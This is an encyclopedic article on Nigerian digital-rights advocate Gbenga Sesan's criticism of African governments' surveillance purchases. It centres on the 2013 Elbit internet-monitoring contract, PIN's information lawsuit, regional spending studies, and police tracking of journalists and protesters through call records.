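# Gbenga Sesan's criticism of state surveillance technology in Africa

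## Who is Gbenga Sesan, and what does he object to?

Gbenga Sesan (born 1977) is a Nigerian engineer and the executive director of Paradigm Initiative (PIN), a non-profit organisation for digital rights and digital inclusion in Africa. Since 2013 he has argued that African governments buy surveillance technology (equipment or software used to watch, locate or identify people, or to intercept their communications) before they have the laws and oversight to control it. He sees journalists, activists and political opponents as the likely victims. His most detailed statements date from 2013 and 2014, when PIN was still called Paradigm Initiative Nigeria, and concern Nigeria. His later statements cover the whole continent and are more general.

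### From computer classes to policy

Sesan earned an engineering degree at Obafemi Awolowo University in 2002 and founded PIN in 2007 at a cybercafe in Ajegunle, a poor district of Lagos. The organisation began by teaching young people to use computers. In *As physical civic space shrinks, many turn to digital platforms*, a 2025 interview with CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, he traced the idea to his childhood, when someone refused him access to a computer and he promised himself that he would help others in the same position.

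In Nigeria at that time, Sesan told CIVICUS, "the police assumed anyone with a laptop was a cybercriminal", so everyone PIN trained risked arrest. Journalists were also in trouble under cybercrime laws. Sesan and his colleagues decided that protecting young people meant changing the law as well as teaching skills, so they took up policy advocacy and began to document violations. By 2025 PIN was doing so in 27 countries.

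This account compresses the chronology a little. Nigeria's Cybercrime Act dates from 2015, and in 2013 International Business Times reported that a cyber security bill had been stuck in drafting for years. Any earlier arrests must have rested on older statutes or on suspicion alone. In *Security vs Freedom*, a short case study for a meeting on internet rights, Sesan (2014) dates PIN's stronger focus on policy to the first quarter of 2013. Internews, a media development organisation, and Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, provided support. Citizen Lab also traces spyware to the governments that use it, so one of Sesan's backers was also a source of outside evidence on African surveillance.

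PIN now has offices in Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Sesan has sat on the leadership panel of the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, as Paradigm Initiative (2024) reported in its May newsletter. His work carries some personal risk. He told the BusinessDay journalist Obinna Emelike in 2024 that people had warned him to leave the country, and added that his only passport is Nigerian.

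PIN publishes much of what it documents in Londa, its annual report on digital rights in African countries. It has issued a report of this kind every year since 2016, according to Africanews' *Digital rights in Africa* (2020). The 2025 edition, discussed in Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026), uses 12 indicators to score 29 countries out of 60 on their respect for the standards of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The score is a poor guide to surveillance because it also covers internet shutdowns, digital inclusion, child safety online and other matters. Egypt's score rose from 32 to 38 even though its laws still allowed indefinite surveillance without clear safeguards.

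### What the tools do

In *Safety and regulating risks*, Roberts (2023) divides the surveillance technology that African states buy into five groups. The differences matter because a defence against one kind of tool may do nothing against another.

Internet interception means capturing messages and browsing activity as they pass through a network. An agency has equipment installed at a telecommunications operator to copy the traffic, or a selected part of it, for analysts to search. "Lawful interception" is interception authorised by law.

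Phone interception does the same for calls and text messages. TheNigeriaLawyer explains that the systems of Circles, a company with ties to the Israeli firm NSO Group, exploit flaws in telephone networks to access calls, texts and a phone's location. Spyware is software that an attacker secretly installs on the phone or computer itself. Brookings' *How digital espionage tools exacerbate authoritarianism across Africa* describes Pegasus, NSO Group's product, as giving the attacker full access to the data on a device. Encryption scrambles a message only in transit, so it offers little protection against spyware, which can read the message before it leaves or after it arrives.

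Social media monitoring involves collecting posts, contacts and locations from platforms such as Facebook and X and searching them for names, keywords or links between people. Much of this can be done without breaking into accounts, since the posts are public. To read private messages, a government has to get into the account or obtain the data from the company.

Biometric identity databases hold fingerprints or facial images together with a name and an identity number. States introduce them for passports, elections and public services. They become tools of surveillance when officials connect them to other records. *The State of Deployment of Surveillance Technologies in Africa* (Laibuta, Hove and colleagues, 2024), a report PIN commissioned, counts compulsory SIM card registration in Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Rwanda as a measure that extends surveillance, because it ties a phone number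 to a named person.

A safe city system connects street cameras to a control centre, where police can follow people through public space in real time. It often includes facial recognition (software that matches a face in an image against a database of known faces) and number-plate recognition. In *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans Freedoms* (2026), an article in ADF, a magazine of the United States military's Africa Command, the independent researcher and journalist Heidi Swart described how the system can map one person's movements over months if the operator links the cameras to a population register and stores the results. Roberts warns that facial recognition produces many false matches, disproportionately for people with black or brown skin, and that these errors can lead to the arrest of innocent people.

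### Four claims

Sesan's criticism contains four separate claims, which he has made at different times and with different amounts of support.

His first objection is that states acquire these tools in secret. In *Security vs Freedom*, dated 11 February 2014, he wrote that Nigeria's federal government had awarded "a secret contract" to the Israeli company Elbit Systems for monitoring internet communication. He was relaying a newspaper's report, but he had also encountered the secrecy himself, because the government had missed the seven-day deadline for answering PIN's request for information under Nigeria's 2011 Freedom of Information Act. His complaint is that citizens cannot learn whether their government has bought a monitoring system at all, which is different from an agency's ordinary practice of hiding the targets of an investigation.

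He also claims that governments turn the tools on their critics. In 2013 he predicted this for Nigeria, telling International Business Times that if the country started monitoring, nobody in the media, among active citizens or in civil society "will be safe because abuse will happen", and that politicians would not be safe either once they had left office. He pointed to Nigeria's decades of military rule and to the "dictatorial tendencies of security agencies". In 2024 he told Emelike a story that he saw as confirming the part about politicians. PIN had urged Colonel Sambo Dasuki, the national security adviser in 2013, to respect citizens' rights, but Dasuki did not listen. Years later the state jailed him, and he was asking for his own rights. The story concerns arrest and detention, and does not show that anyone used a surveillance system against Dasuki.

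By 2025, Sesan was reporting that what he had predicted was happening. He told CIVICUS that authorities shut down social media platforms or use them "to track and monitor activists", and that people face arrest for peaceful comments online. He gave two examples of the misuse of personal data. In Nigeria, someone leaked online the passport application details of a person who had protested at an embassy. In Zimbabwe, during the COVID-19 pandemic, someone deliberately disclosed an opposition leader's health status to intimidate the leader's supporters. Sesan did not name the protester or the opposition leader, or say who leaked the passport details.

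Neither case required an interception system or a camera. In the Nigerian case, at least, the protester had presumably given the information to the state for an ordinary purpose, and it became public later, at a time that suited the protester's opponents. Sesan's objection therefore covers both the tools that collect data and how the government protects the data it already holds. A 2024 campaign raised the same concern. Websites were selling slips with Nigerians' national identity numbers for 100 naira, less than ten US cents, and PIN bought the data of a minister and of the head of the National Identity Management Commission to prove it. The commission replied that it had not licensed the sites. Sesan agreed, but asked which of its licensees or staff had supplied them, and wanted the commission to find and punish those responsible. Such a leak can harm a critic, but because it can happen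 without the government meaning to watch anyone, it is weaker evidence of deliberate repression.

Sesan's third claim is that law and oversight are missing, or that governments use them for their own ends. In a 2013 opinion column, which Egbunike and Burbidge quoted on the website Global Voices that July, he asked how a nation with no data privacy law and no "legal provision for interception" could set out to monitor communication. He accepted that national security might be a worthy purpose and that "security agencies need to work", but argued that "Nigeria must put appropriate laws, checks and balances in place first."

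Nigeria's constitution guarantees the privacy of correspondence and telephone conversations, and in his 2014 paper Sesan called the state's activities since the bombings of 2010 "borderline illegal". In 2013 the telecommunications regulator had drafted its own interception rules while a bill on the same subject moved slowly through parliament. Civil society groups objected that such rules should go through the legislature, and Sesan agreed in his paper. Even reforming a law may do little to change how it is enforced. In May 2024 he complained to a panel in Nigeria that police were still arresting journalists under the old wording of section 24 of the Cybercrime Act, which "no longer exists in the form it used to exist". By 2025 he was also accusing African governments of passing laws that make surveillance appear legitimate.

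Sesan's last claim, made in the CIVICUS interview, is that governments are "learning from each other, copying tactics to silence people". It is the least supported of the four. He mentioned harassment of civil society leaders in Cameroon and Ethiopia, and shutdowns that have become routine at elections, but he named no government that had taken a surveillance method from another. Governments can also behave alike because they use the same supplier. Roberts found Chinese banks lending African governments the money to buy packages of surveillance technology from Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE, and two neighbours who buy the same package will look alike even if their officials never talk to each other. Copying is easier to believe for repressive laws, since their text is public and a ministry can reuse it.

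### Spyware and facial recognition

Sesan has said little under his own name about two of the most intrusive tools. His only known direct remark on spyware dates from July 2015, after a leak of documents from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying software. The leak led to allegations against the government of Bayelsa, a state in southern Nigeria. Sesan said that the affair "could point to a bigger systematic programme by the government", but he offered no further evidence for this in the remark that TechCabal reprinted. The governor's spokesman called the allegations untrue. According to TechCabal, PIN also wrote to President Muhammadu Buhari to ask for an investigation into allegations of illegal spying by one sitting governor and three former ones, which the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times had raised in a series of investigative reports.

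No direct statement by Sesan on facial recognition has come to light. That criticism comes from PIN, chiefly in the report by Laibuta and colleagues, which Sesan announced at a conference in Ljubljana on 24 May 2024. He had already urged action on its findings in November 2023, at a meeting in Mauritius where the researchers presented them to activists, officials and technology companies, according to Zawya (2023). The report can fairly be treated as a position he endorses, though its wording and evidence are the researchers'.

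They find that governments often use tools such as mobile spyware, internet interception, biometric data gathering, social media monitoring, facial recognition and number-plate identification for "mass citizen surveillance that results in harm". They conclude from studies of fifteen countries that state surveillance is "pervasive throughout Africa". The country chapters are more careful than the summary. For instance, the report describes the fears of people in the Republic of Congo who feel constantly watched, but notes that most of these claims "cannot be verified" because surveillance is secret. It also says that surveillance is "not inherently unlawful" where it is legal and necessary, which is close to what Sesan wrote in 2013.

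### Companies, and a place to report

Sesan blames social media platforms as well as governments. He told CIVICUS that platforms that used to be safe places for organising are "now aligned with governments" because they find it "easier to cooperate with the dictators in power" than to risk a ban and lose profits. He said a government can label an activist group a terrorist organisation and then easily obtain its members' data from the platform. His argument was about the companies' incentives, and he gave no case in which one had handed over data this way.

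PIN had been making a version of this criticism for more than a decade, against different companies. An early policy brief, Paradigm Initiative's *An Internet Freedom Charter For Nigeria*, criticised "corporate complicity" in government spying. One of its examples was DigiVox, a lawful interception firm that listed Nigeria's State Security Service and all the country's private telecommunications operators as clients. A global platform's cooperation is harder to excuse than a telephone company's, and perhaps also less certain, because the platform can survive a ban in one country while a telephone company needs a licence from the state where it operates.

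At RightsCon 2025, a human rights and technology conference in Taiwan, Sesan said that governments were exploiting vague cyber laws to silence journalists. He urged reporters who face digital threats to use Ripoti, PIN's reporting platform, so that PIN and its partners could give them legal and strategic support, the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported. PIN launched Ripoti (Swahili for "report") on 30 April 2021 to collect accounts of surveillance, internet shutdowns, cyberbullying and illegal access to user data, according to Civic Tech Africa's *New civic tech tool*. The platform works in French and English, and PIN promises confidentiality.

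Ripoti is better suited to abuses that people can see than to secret surveillance. A journalist knows when the police arrest someone or take a laptop, and can report it on a form the same day. People usually do not know when an agency intercepts their calls or when their phone carries spyware, so the most secret kinds of surveillance are the least likely to be reported to PIN through Ripoti.

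## What did Sesan do about Nigeria's 2013 internet monitoring contract?

On 24 April 2013 the Israeli defence electronics company Elbit Systems (2013) announced a contract worth about $40 million to supply "a country in Africa" with its Wise Intelligence Technology system within two years. The system collects data from many sources and helps analysts process it and pass on the results. Elbit planned to link it to two of its other products. One gathers open-source intelligence, which is material anyone can find, such as public social media posts. The other, PC Surveillance Systems, is for "covert intelligence gathering", and its name suggests software that reads a target's computer.

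A day later the Nigerian online newspaper Premium Times, citing anonymous officials in President Goodluck Jonathan's administration, identified the country as Nigeria. According to International Business Times, the newspaper wrote that the system would let the government access all computers and read all of citizens' email, which went well beyond Elbit's announcement. Elbit refused to comment and the government stayed silent. Obia (2013), in *The Internet Surveillance Controversy*, reported that presidential aides claimed not to know of the contract and that the information minister, Labaran Maku, did not answer calls or texts. Obia added that Elbit had openly named Brazil and Lithuania as buyers of other surveillance systems, so it was unusual for the company to conceal a customer.

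Within days, Sesan called the story credible. He told International Business Times that Premium Times had a reputation for "uncomfortable but true stories", and that the government was usually quick to deny such reports but had not denied this one. Neither reason is strong, since a government may also refuse to discuss a false story about its intelligence agencies.

### The budget lines

Sesan found better evidence in the 2013 federal budget. On 4 May he posted a series of tweets about the sums the government had set aside for monitoring equipment. *Paradigm Initiative Nigeria Seeks Information on Surveillance Systems in Nigeria* (Poetranto, 2013), a Citizen Lab article, gives the exact amount for one budget line and describes two others as similarly large. Premium Times' *$61M Spying Equipment Arrives In Abuja, Will Track Nigerians' Online Activities* (2013) gives the total for all three.

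| Budget line | Amount | Elbit product with a similar name |
|---|---|---|
| Wise Intelligence Network Harvest Analyzer System | 4.31 billion naira ($27.6 million) | Wise Intelligence Technology |
| Open Source Internet Monitoring System | About 5.18 billion naira (about $34 million) together with the line below | Open Source Intelligence |
| Personal Internet Surveillance System | Included in the line above | PC Surveillance Systems |
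| Total | 9.496 billion naira ($61.26 million) | |

Sesan's own total was $61.9 million, but he counted a fourth line, for encrypted communication equipment.

Readers can't check the claims of an anonymous official, who may be mistaken or want to mislead a reporter, but anyone could open the budget and see that the government had allocated money for an internet monitoring system. The wording also pointed to Elbit, probably not by coincidence. "Wise Intelligence" is part of the company's product name, and each of the three budget lines resembles part of Elbit's announcement from ten days earlier.

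Still, a budget line permits spending but does not prove that anyone signed a contract, paid a supplier or switched a system on. The three lines came to about $21 million more than Elbit's announced price. In November Premium Times reported that it was not known what had happened to this money. Its anonymous sources said that the contract had first gone to a security firm owned by a Nigerian politician and businessman, whom the newspaper did not name.

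### "Lazy governance"

In May Sesan set out his objections in a column for the Nigerian online newspaper YNaija. He presented the contract as the latest of the government's "lazy solutions". He had already made this complaint to the finance minister, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, at a workshop on 6 April. The government had removed a petrol subsidy while still discussing it with labour groups, and protests followed across the country. It was also paying about 10,000 former militants from the Niger Delta $419 a month, and was considering a similar amnesty for the Islamist group Boko Haram.

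Sesan accused the government of avoiding the work of legislating on surveillance. The budget already provided for the equipment, but the National Assembly had not passed the interception bill, which citizens could have examined at public hearings. Sesan thought funding the equipment before passing the law was especially dangerous because the security agencies still used "military-era tactics". He wrote that journalists would be "easy targets" and that the opposition and outspoken citizens could lose their rights too.

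The word "lazy" fits a government that skips legislation because the process is slow, but not one that deliberately avoids it to escape control. Sesan seems to have suspected both motives, since he also wrote that the budget and the contract revealed Jonathan's true intentions. The claim that Nigeria had no legal provision for interception also needs qualifying. Paradigm Initiative Nigeria's *Reality Check* (2014) mentions a 2006 fraud law that requires a warrant before anyone can obtain telecommunications data, though this requirement falls far short of a set of rules for monitoring a country's internet traffic.

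Sesan's February 2014 case study gave the historical background. The military ruled Nigeria from January 1966 to October 1979 and again from the last day of 1983 to May 1999, about 29 of the 33 years between 1966 and 1999. Civil society leaders fled into exile, and media organisations that reported the news faced threats, attacks and even death. Someone who had lived through this had good reason to doubt that the security agencies would restrain themselves.

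Section 37 of the 1999 constitution, the privacy guarantee quoted in the case study, mentions "telegraphic communications" but not the internet. An email is still correspondence on any ordinary reading. Section 45 allows a law to restrict the right if the restriction is reasonably justifiable in a democratic society, for purposes that include defence and public safety. Sesan did not discuss section 45, but it supports his demand that legislation come first, because it covers restrictions made by law and gives officials no general permission.

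Paradigm Initiative Nigeria took the same case to policymakers in its first policy brief, which Sesan wrote with the journalist Bankole Oluwafemi. It was released on 29 May, Nigeria's Democracy Day. Sesan and Oluwafemi argued that there was reason to suspect the government's motives, because the Occupy Nigeria protests of January 2012 had begun as a Twitter hashtag and the president of the Senate had called for a clampdown on social media that July. They accepted that surveillance within clear legal boundaries "is not abhorrent by itself", but asked the government to annul the contract rather than wait until Nigeria had suitable laws.

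The brief also cited evidence of foreign suppliers other than Elbit. In January 2013 Citizen Lab had found PacketShaper devices, made by the American company Blue Coat, on networks associated with the internet providers IPNX and Cobranet. In April it reported FinFisher servers on a network run by Suburban Telecom. Privacy International's *Nigerian government under fire for expansion of surveillance programs* explains that PacketShaper is mainly a tool for managing traffic, although operators can also use it for surveillance. FinFisher is spyware that can steal passwords, monitor Skype calls and turn on a computer's camera, and its British maker marketed it to governments. These findings did not depend on anonymous officials, but a server's location on a Nigerian network does not establish who was operating it or against whom.

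### The information request and the lawsuit

On 6 May PIN filed a freedom of information request for details of the contract and how the government had awarded it. Sesan wrote in his column that the request went to the presidency, but Oluwafemi wrote in TechCabal that it went to the finance ministry. The seven-day deadline passed without an answer. "So we've gone to court," Sesan told International Business Times.

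PIN wanted an order of mandamus, which compels a public official to carry out a legal duty. Under the Federal High Court's rules, it first needed permission to apply. Its lawyer filed the motion on 5 June and argued it the next day, stressing that the Freedom of Information Act does not require applicants to show a specific interest in the information they request. The motion named Reuben Abati, Jonathan's special adviser on media and publicity, as the respondent.

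Justice Gabriel Kolawole refused permission on 3 July and struck out the motion. According to Media Rights Agenda's *In the Federal High Court of Nigeria* (2013), he did so because PIN had not shown that the respondent, Dr. Reuben Abati, was a public institution or had awarded the contract. The judge therefore treated Abati as "a presumably private citizen", whom the court could not compel in this way.

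Kolawole also criticised the Act itself. He saw no logic in giving people a right to information without asking why they needed it, and warned that "busy bodies" would waste public money and time. He cited Edward Snowden, who had just leaked secret documents about American surveillance, to support his view that no country opens all its records. He urged the National Assembly to limit access to people with a genuine need. The comparison with Snowden was poor because Snowden had released documents without authority, while PIN had used a procedure that the legislature had created. The judge did not decide whether national security entitled the government to withhold the contract.

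PIN appealed on four grounds, according to Media Rights Agenda's *NGO Appeals Federal High Court Ruling*. It argued that Kolawole had decided the whole case when he should only have asked whether PIN had an arguable one, that he had relied on irrelevant matters such as Snowden, and that he had raised the question of Abati's status himself without giving PIN a chance to address it. It also argued that a request should go to the official who holds the record, even if that official took no part in the contract. PIN asked the Court of Appeal to send the case to a different judge.

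The complaint about Abati's status is partly justified, because the judge rejected the motion on a point that PIN had no proper chance to argue. But PIN had risked this by naming an adviser when it could have named an institution. In a later information case, it sued the Ministry of Science and Technology and its minister. Nigeria Communications Week reported that Nnamdi Dimgba, another judge of the same court, let that application go ahead.

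The Court of Appeal set the hearing for 4 February 2015, nineteen months after Kolawole's ruling. No report of that hearing or of any judgment has been found.

### The minister's reply

Maku eventually defended the government on Channels Television. Egbunike and Burbidge quote him in *Nigerian Government to Ramp Up Internet Surveillance?* as saying, "There is no country in the world where communication is not monitored." He added that Nigeria faced terrorism and that monitoring did not mean an "assault on the rights of citizens". In another statement, which Privacy International quotes, he argued that even the United States spied on its citizens' email to protect its internal security.

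Sesan had asked which law would authorise the monitoring and what checks would prevent abuse, and Maku's quoted remarks address neither point. Sesan did not think that Nigeria should avoid monitoring communications altogether. Maku's reply is a fair answer to anyone who does, because Boko Haram was a real threat. Privacy International cites an estimate that the group had killed 3,600 people since 2009.

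Privacy International replied to the comparison with other countries that the American programmes rested on dubious legal grounds and that such surveillance was being challenged in several courts. Court challenges at least let judges examine the rules, whereas PIN could not even obtain the contract. Maku's promise about citizens' rights depended on trust in the security forces. Earlier that year, they had reportedly arrested four journalists for writing that Jonathan wanted to frustrate the opposition, partly through surveillance.

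### The order to suspend the contract

On 30 May, the day after PIN released its brief, the House of Representatives voted unanimously to investigate the contract and told the government to suspend all action on it. Ibrahim Gusau, who proposed the motion, argued that the secret award had breached section 37 and the laws on public procurement and fiscal responsibility. Ndiribe and Ovuakporie (2013) reported in the newspaper Vanguard that four committees had three weeks to present their findings.

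In July Gusau was still planning to summon the national security adviser. He told Saturday Punch (*$40m spying contract*, 2013) that the government "cannot spend our money without appropriation". This argument was weak if Poetranto is right that the 2013 Appropriation Act included the monitoring systems, because legislators would then have approved the money themselves, perhaps without noticing. The House had a stronger case when it objected that the contract had been awarded in secret.

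The government showed little sign of obeying. A security official told Saturday Punch that the National Assembly was "free to make all the noise" but that the contract would go ahead. The newspaper also reported that the presidency was keeping quiet to give the impression that it had yielded. According to Poetranto, Jonathan was reportedly considering cancelling the contract in May, and had called in Elbit's managers over their press release, which may have breached confidentiality. If so, he was more concerned about the publicity than about the lack of a law.

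In late November, Premium Times reported that Elbit employees had arrived in Abuja to install the system. Its sources expected the installation to be at the headquarters of the National Intelligence Agency. About 20 Nigerian intelligence officers were training in Haifa, where Elbit is based. Sesan wrote the following February that "contract implementation has since commenced". He gave no source, but may have relied on Premium Times.

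Drop Site News' *Epstein Flipped Israel’s Gaza-Tested Biometric Scanners Into Nigeria Ports Deal for UAE*, a 2026 investigation based partly on leaked emails, dates the technicians' arrival to 26 November. It also says that former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak had contacted Elbit's chairman on 19 May, while critics in Nigeria were attacking the contract. That contact is not evidence that Elbit completed the installation. There is also no public record of whom the Nigerian authorities monitored with the system, if they ever used it.

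### Results of the campaign

Sesan's main success was giving other people evidence they could check. International Business Times credited him with finding and publicising the budget document, and Privacy International used the budget allocation in its criticism of the government. His influence on the House's decision is harder to measure, because opposition parties and several media organisations had been protesting for weeks and Gusau is not reported to have mentioned PIN in his arguments.

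The campaign did not stop the project or secure the laws that Sesan wanted before the equipment arrived. As far as the public record shows, PIN never obtained the contract through its 2013 request, and a judge in its lawsuit called for a narrower Freedom of Information Act. The government also kept budgeting for surveillance. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2014* (2014) noted several allocations for specialised equipment in the 2014 budget, an early part of the spending that the Institute of Development Studies' *Nigeria spending billions of dollars on harmful surveillance of citizens* later criticised.

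## Does the evidence bear out his warnings?

Researchers and reporters independent of Sesan have gathered a good deal of evidence on his claims that African governments import surveillance technology and use it to watch their critics. The imports are easier to check because purchases leave traces in budgets, loan agreements and shipping records, while an agency that intercepts a call usually holds the only record of the interception.

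### How much governments have spent

The main figures come from two studies by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research institute, and the African Digital Rights Network, which it convenes. The first, *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts, Gitahi and colleagues, 2023), traces which companies supplied cameras, interception tools and other surveillance technology to Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. The five governments together spend at least $1 billion a year on this technology, according to IDS's *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023). Nigeria's known contracts between 2013 and 2022 total at least $2.7 billion, or about $12 per citizen over the whole period.

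The annual figure is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Nigeria's contracts average $270 million a year, which leaves some $730 million a year for the other four countries. Yet the Institute of Development Studies calls Malawi's investment modest, and its figures for safe city systems in Ghana, Morocco and Zambia, over $250 million each, are totals rather than annual amounts. The Nigerian figure covers known contracts in stated years, so it is safer to quote.

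The second study, published in March 2026, covers more countries but fewer tools. Its editors, Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi, looked at public cameras with facial or number-plate recognition in 11 countries. Chinese companies supplied most of the systems. *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) lists costs and camera numbers by country. The last column below divides each country's cost by its number of cameras.

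| Country | Cost | Smart cameras | Cost per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | $470 million | 10,000 | $47,000 |
| Mauritius | $456 million | 4,143 | $110,000 |
| Kenya | $219 million | 2,000 | $110,000 |
| Zambia | $210 million | 1,600 | $131,000 |
| Uganda | $189 million | 5,000 | $38,000 |
| Senegal | $167 million | 500 | $334,000 |
| Mozambique | $147 million | 450 | $327,000 |
| Egypt | $58 million | 6,000 | $9,700 |

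Zimbabwe spent $10 million on an unknown number of cameras. Algeria has 5,000 cameras and Rwanda 849, both at an unknown cost.

A camera in Senegal can hardly cost more than thirty times as much as one in Egypt, so these sums must pay for different things. Nigeria's $470 million is for a single project, the National Public Security Communication System. *Nigeria Emerges as Africa's Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology* (Onyeagoro, 2026) describes it as a system for police video conferencing as well as surveillance. The IDS researchers attribute the whole amount to facial and number-plate recognition, which probably overstates what Nigeria spent on those two functions.

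The figures also have smaller discrepancies. The listed costs add up to $1.93 billion, less than the $2.1 billion Ozibo reports, and the cost given for Zambia's safe city system is over $250 million in the 2023 study but $210 million in the 2026 one. The omissions are probably larger. The researchers explain in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* that governments often keep such spending secret, and that the study found no figures for two of the 11 countries, had incomplete accounts for the other nine, and left out 44 African countries. The totals are therefore best read as a rough minimum.

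The spending totals show that governments buy this equipment on a large scale and mostly from abroad, as Sesan says. The financing also encourages big purchases. In an example from Semafor, a government could receive a $250 million loan from China Eximbank on condition that it buys Hikvision cameras and a Huawei or ZTE control centre. But the totals cannot show whether the cameras work, or whether the police use them to find stolen cars or to record who attends a rally.

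PIN's own study of deployment, which Laibuta and colleagues published in May 2024, adds cases and suppliers but gives no total cost. Its Nigerian case studies cover surveillance by governors of southern states and a mobile app from the country's financial crimes agency. Laibuta and colleagues write that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Rwanda "occasionally" use surveillance technology to single out people with divergent opinions for abuse, imprisonment and torture. This charge is serious but narrower than the claim of mass surveillance in the study's summary.

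PIN's study and the 2026 IDS study also share a funder. The Open Society Foundations supported PIN's work and, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, the IDS report. The shared funding is no reason to doubt a contract that anyone can look up, but it matters more for the studies' judgements about harm, since the same small group of funders and researchers funds and produces much of this literature.

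### From the budget to the equipment

In 2013 Sesan had little evidence on the Elbit contract beyond the budget. Reporters have since documented budget lines, payments and deliveries for a Nigerian police system called COBWEB. In *Surveillance by proxy*, an investigation for Nigeria's International Centre for Investigative Reporting, Akewushola found 4 billion naira for the system's activation and upgrade in the 2023 budget, and 2.9 billion in each of the next two years. In December 2023 the police paid 2.62 billion naira to a Nigerian company, Ontrac Technologies. When Akewushola visited Ontrac's registered address in Abuja, he found a house whose guards had never heard of the company.

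Between May and July 2024, Ontrac received at least 63 consignments from Signum Intelligence, a British company. Signum sells devices that identify nearby phones and systems that locate a phone through weaknesses in the telephone network. However, the trade records describe the goods as antenna modules, electronic modules and cables. The cybersecurity expert OluGbenga Odeyemi told Akewushola that police could use such parts for secure radio communication as well as for tracking. The police have never disclosed what COBWEB can do, although a former Kano police commissioner called it a tracking system.

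TheNigeriaLawyer summarised Citizen Lab's 2020 research on Circles, a phone interception company, as showing that Nigeria's government had bought equipment to spy on calls and text messages. Citizen Lab identified likely customers by scanning the internet for firewalls with a distinctive configuration. This technique can show that a system exists, but not whose phone it has located.

Nigeria's 2021 supplementary budget included a line for the National Intelligence Agency to intercept WhatsApp. This is better evidence of intent than of ability, because WhatsApp encrypts messages and the agency would need access to a phone or an account to read them.

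African governments are still buying surveillance technology, sometimes openly. On 20 October 2026 the government of Osun, a state in south-western Nigeria, announced a statewide surveillance system to tackle insecurity (Abdulrasheed, 2026, *Osun plans statewide AI surveillance system, drones to tackle insecurity*). The supplier is Hefei Shengwen Information Technology, a Chinese company. NigerianEye's *Osun* (2026) lists drones, radar, robotics and AI-enabled cameras, which would cover schools, hospitals, banks, farms and bus parks and send their data to one command centre.

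Osun named its supplier, which the federal government did not do in 2013. But NigerianEye's account of the announcement includes no price and no rules on who may search the footage. It also does not mention facial recognition, so it would be premature to count Osun as a buyer of that technology. A month later, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Nigeria to Use AI in Intelligence Overhaul* that the federal government planned to expand its use of AI and drones in intelligence work, with people checking the AI's output.

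### Journalists traced through their friends

In the best-documented cases of Nigerian police tracking journalists, the police used call records rather than spyware or cameras. Phone companies keep these records, which list which number contacted which, when and from where.

In August 2018 Samuel Ogundipe, a reporter for Premium Times, published an article about a communication between Nigeria's police chief and its vice president. Police looking for his source first summoned his colleague Azeezat Adedigba. They questioned her about a series of serious crimes and used her phone to call him to the station, after which the allegations against her disappeared. Both reporters told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom organisation, that officers had shown them their call records, and Ogundipe concluded that the police had been looking for someone "close enough to me to be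 used as bait".

CPJ's *How Nigeria’s police used telecom surveillance to lure and arrest journalists*, published in 2020, describes two more such cases. In 2019 police wanted Gidado Yushau and Alfred Olufemi over a report about a factory whose owner later became a presidential adviser. They tricked Wunmi Ashafa, a journalist at an unrelated news agency, into a meeting and made her summon a colleague, Yusuf Yunus. They used him to catch the web developer of Yushau's site. They held the developer for five nights and drove him more than 1,200 kilometres before he helped them find Yushau. In 2017 police had reached the publisher Tega Oghenedoro through a similar chain of acquaintances. One of these men remembered officers saying they had "bugged" the phones, which would mean interception, but his recollection is the only evidence for this.

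Peter Okasanmi, a police spokesman in Kwara State, declined to discuss the 2019 case but confirmed to CPJ that police track suspects through their registered SIM cards. "We have our own equipment we are using," he said. CPJ also found that regulations let senior officers obtain call data without a judge's warrant.

In these cases, it is nearly proved that the surveillance tools led to the arrests. People in three separate investigations gave matching accounts, two of them saw the records, and a police spokesman described the practice. But the cases fit Sesan's claim about critics better than his claim about imports. Police needed phone companies' records and a law that makes people register their SIM cards, so a ban on foreign interception equipment would not have protected Ogundipe.

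Akewushola found police still using the method in 2025. The journalist Friday Alefia had published allegations against a member of parliament, who denied them. After suspicious phone calls, Alefia changed hotels every night, and he later removed his SIM cards and relied mainly on Wi-Fi. By his account, officers then listed the people he phoned most often, whom they called "soft targets". They considered arresting his pastor but decided against it because the news might spread through the church's WhatsApp group and warn Alefia. Instead, they arrested the caretaker of his compound, who led them to his door. Alefia spent 86 days in detention on cybercrime charges.

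### The arrests around the 2024 protests

Protesters describe the same method. Juwon Sanyaolu was organising a protest against hunger for 12 June 2024. He told Akewushola that police arrested him at a Lagos shopping centre the day before, after detaining the friend he called most, and that they admitted this during his interrogation. Daniel Akande helped lead the larger #EndBadGovernance protests that August, and police arrested him during a church service on 1 September. He met about four people whom police had detained because of him, including a former driver and a woman who had printed his banners. Akande inferred from who was detained that police had his communication history, but he could not say what technology they had used.

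The police did not reply when Akewushola asked whether they had used COBWEB against journalists or activists. The timing makes such use possible, because the Signum shipments arrived between May and July 2024. That they did so is only an inference, because an officer with the phone company's call records could have found the same friends.

The case of Angel Innocent is less certain. Armed men from the Office of the National Security Adviser took her from her home in Abuja about a week into the August protests, and she spent nearly two months in detention. Amzat (2026) reports, in *Part I* of an investigation for the Center for Collaborative Investigative Journalism, that she had seen drones filming the crowd. She also said that the men who arrested her had bragged of using digital technology to find her home. Her account doesn't establish which technology they used. The drone footage may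 have identified her, but so may a phone record or an informer. The security adviser's office did not respond when asked to confirm or deny her account.

Nigeria's human rights commission counted 1,200 arrests during the ten days of protest. Amzat, citing protesters he interviewed, writes that security forces used advanced technology to track many of these people to homes and places of worship. The total is of little help in estimating how often this happened, since police can arrest people at a protest without tracking them.

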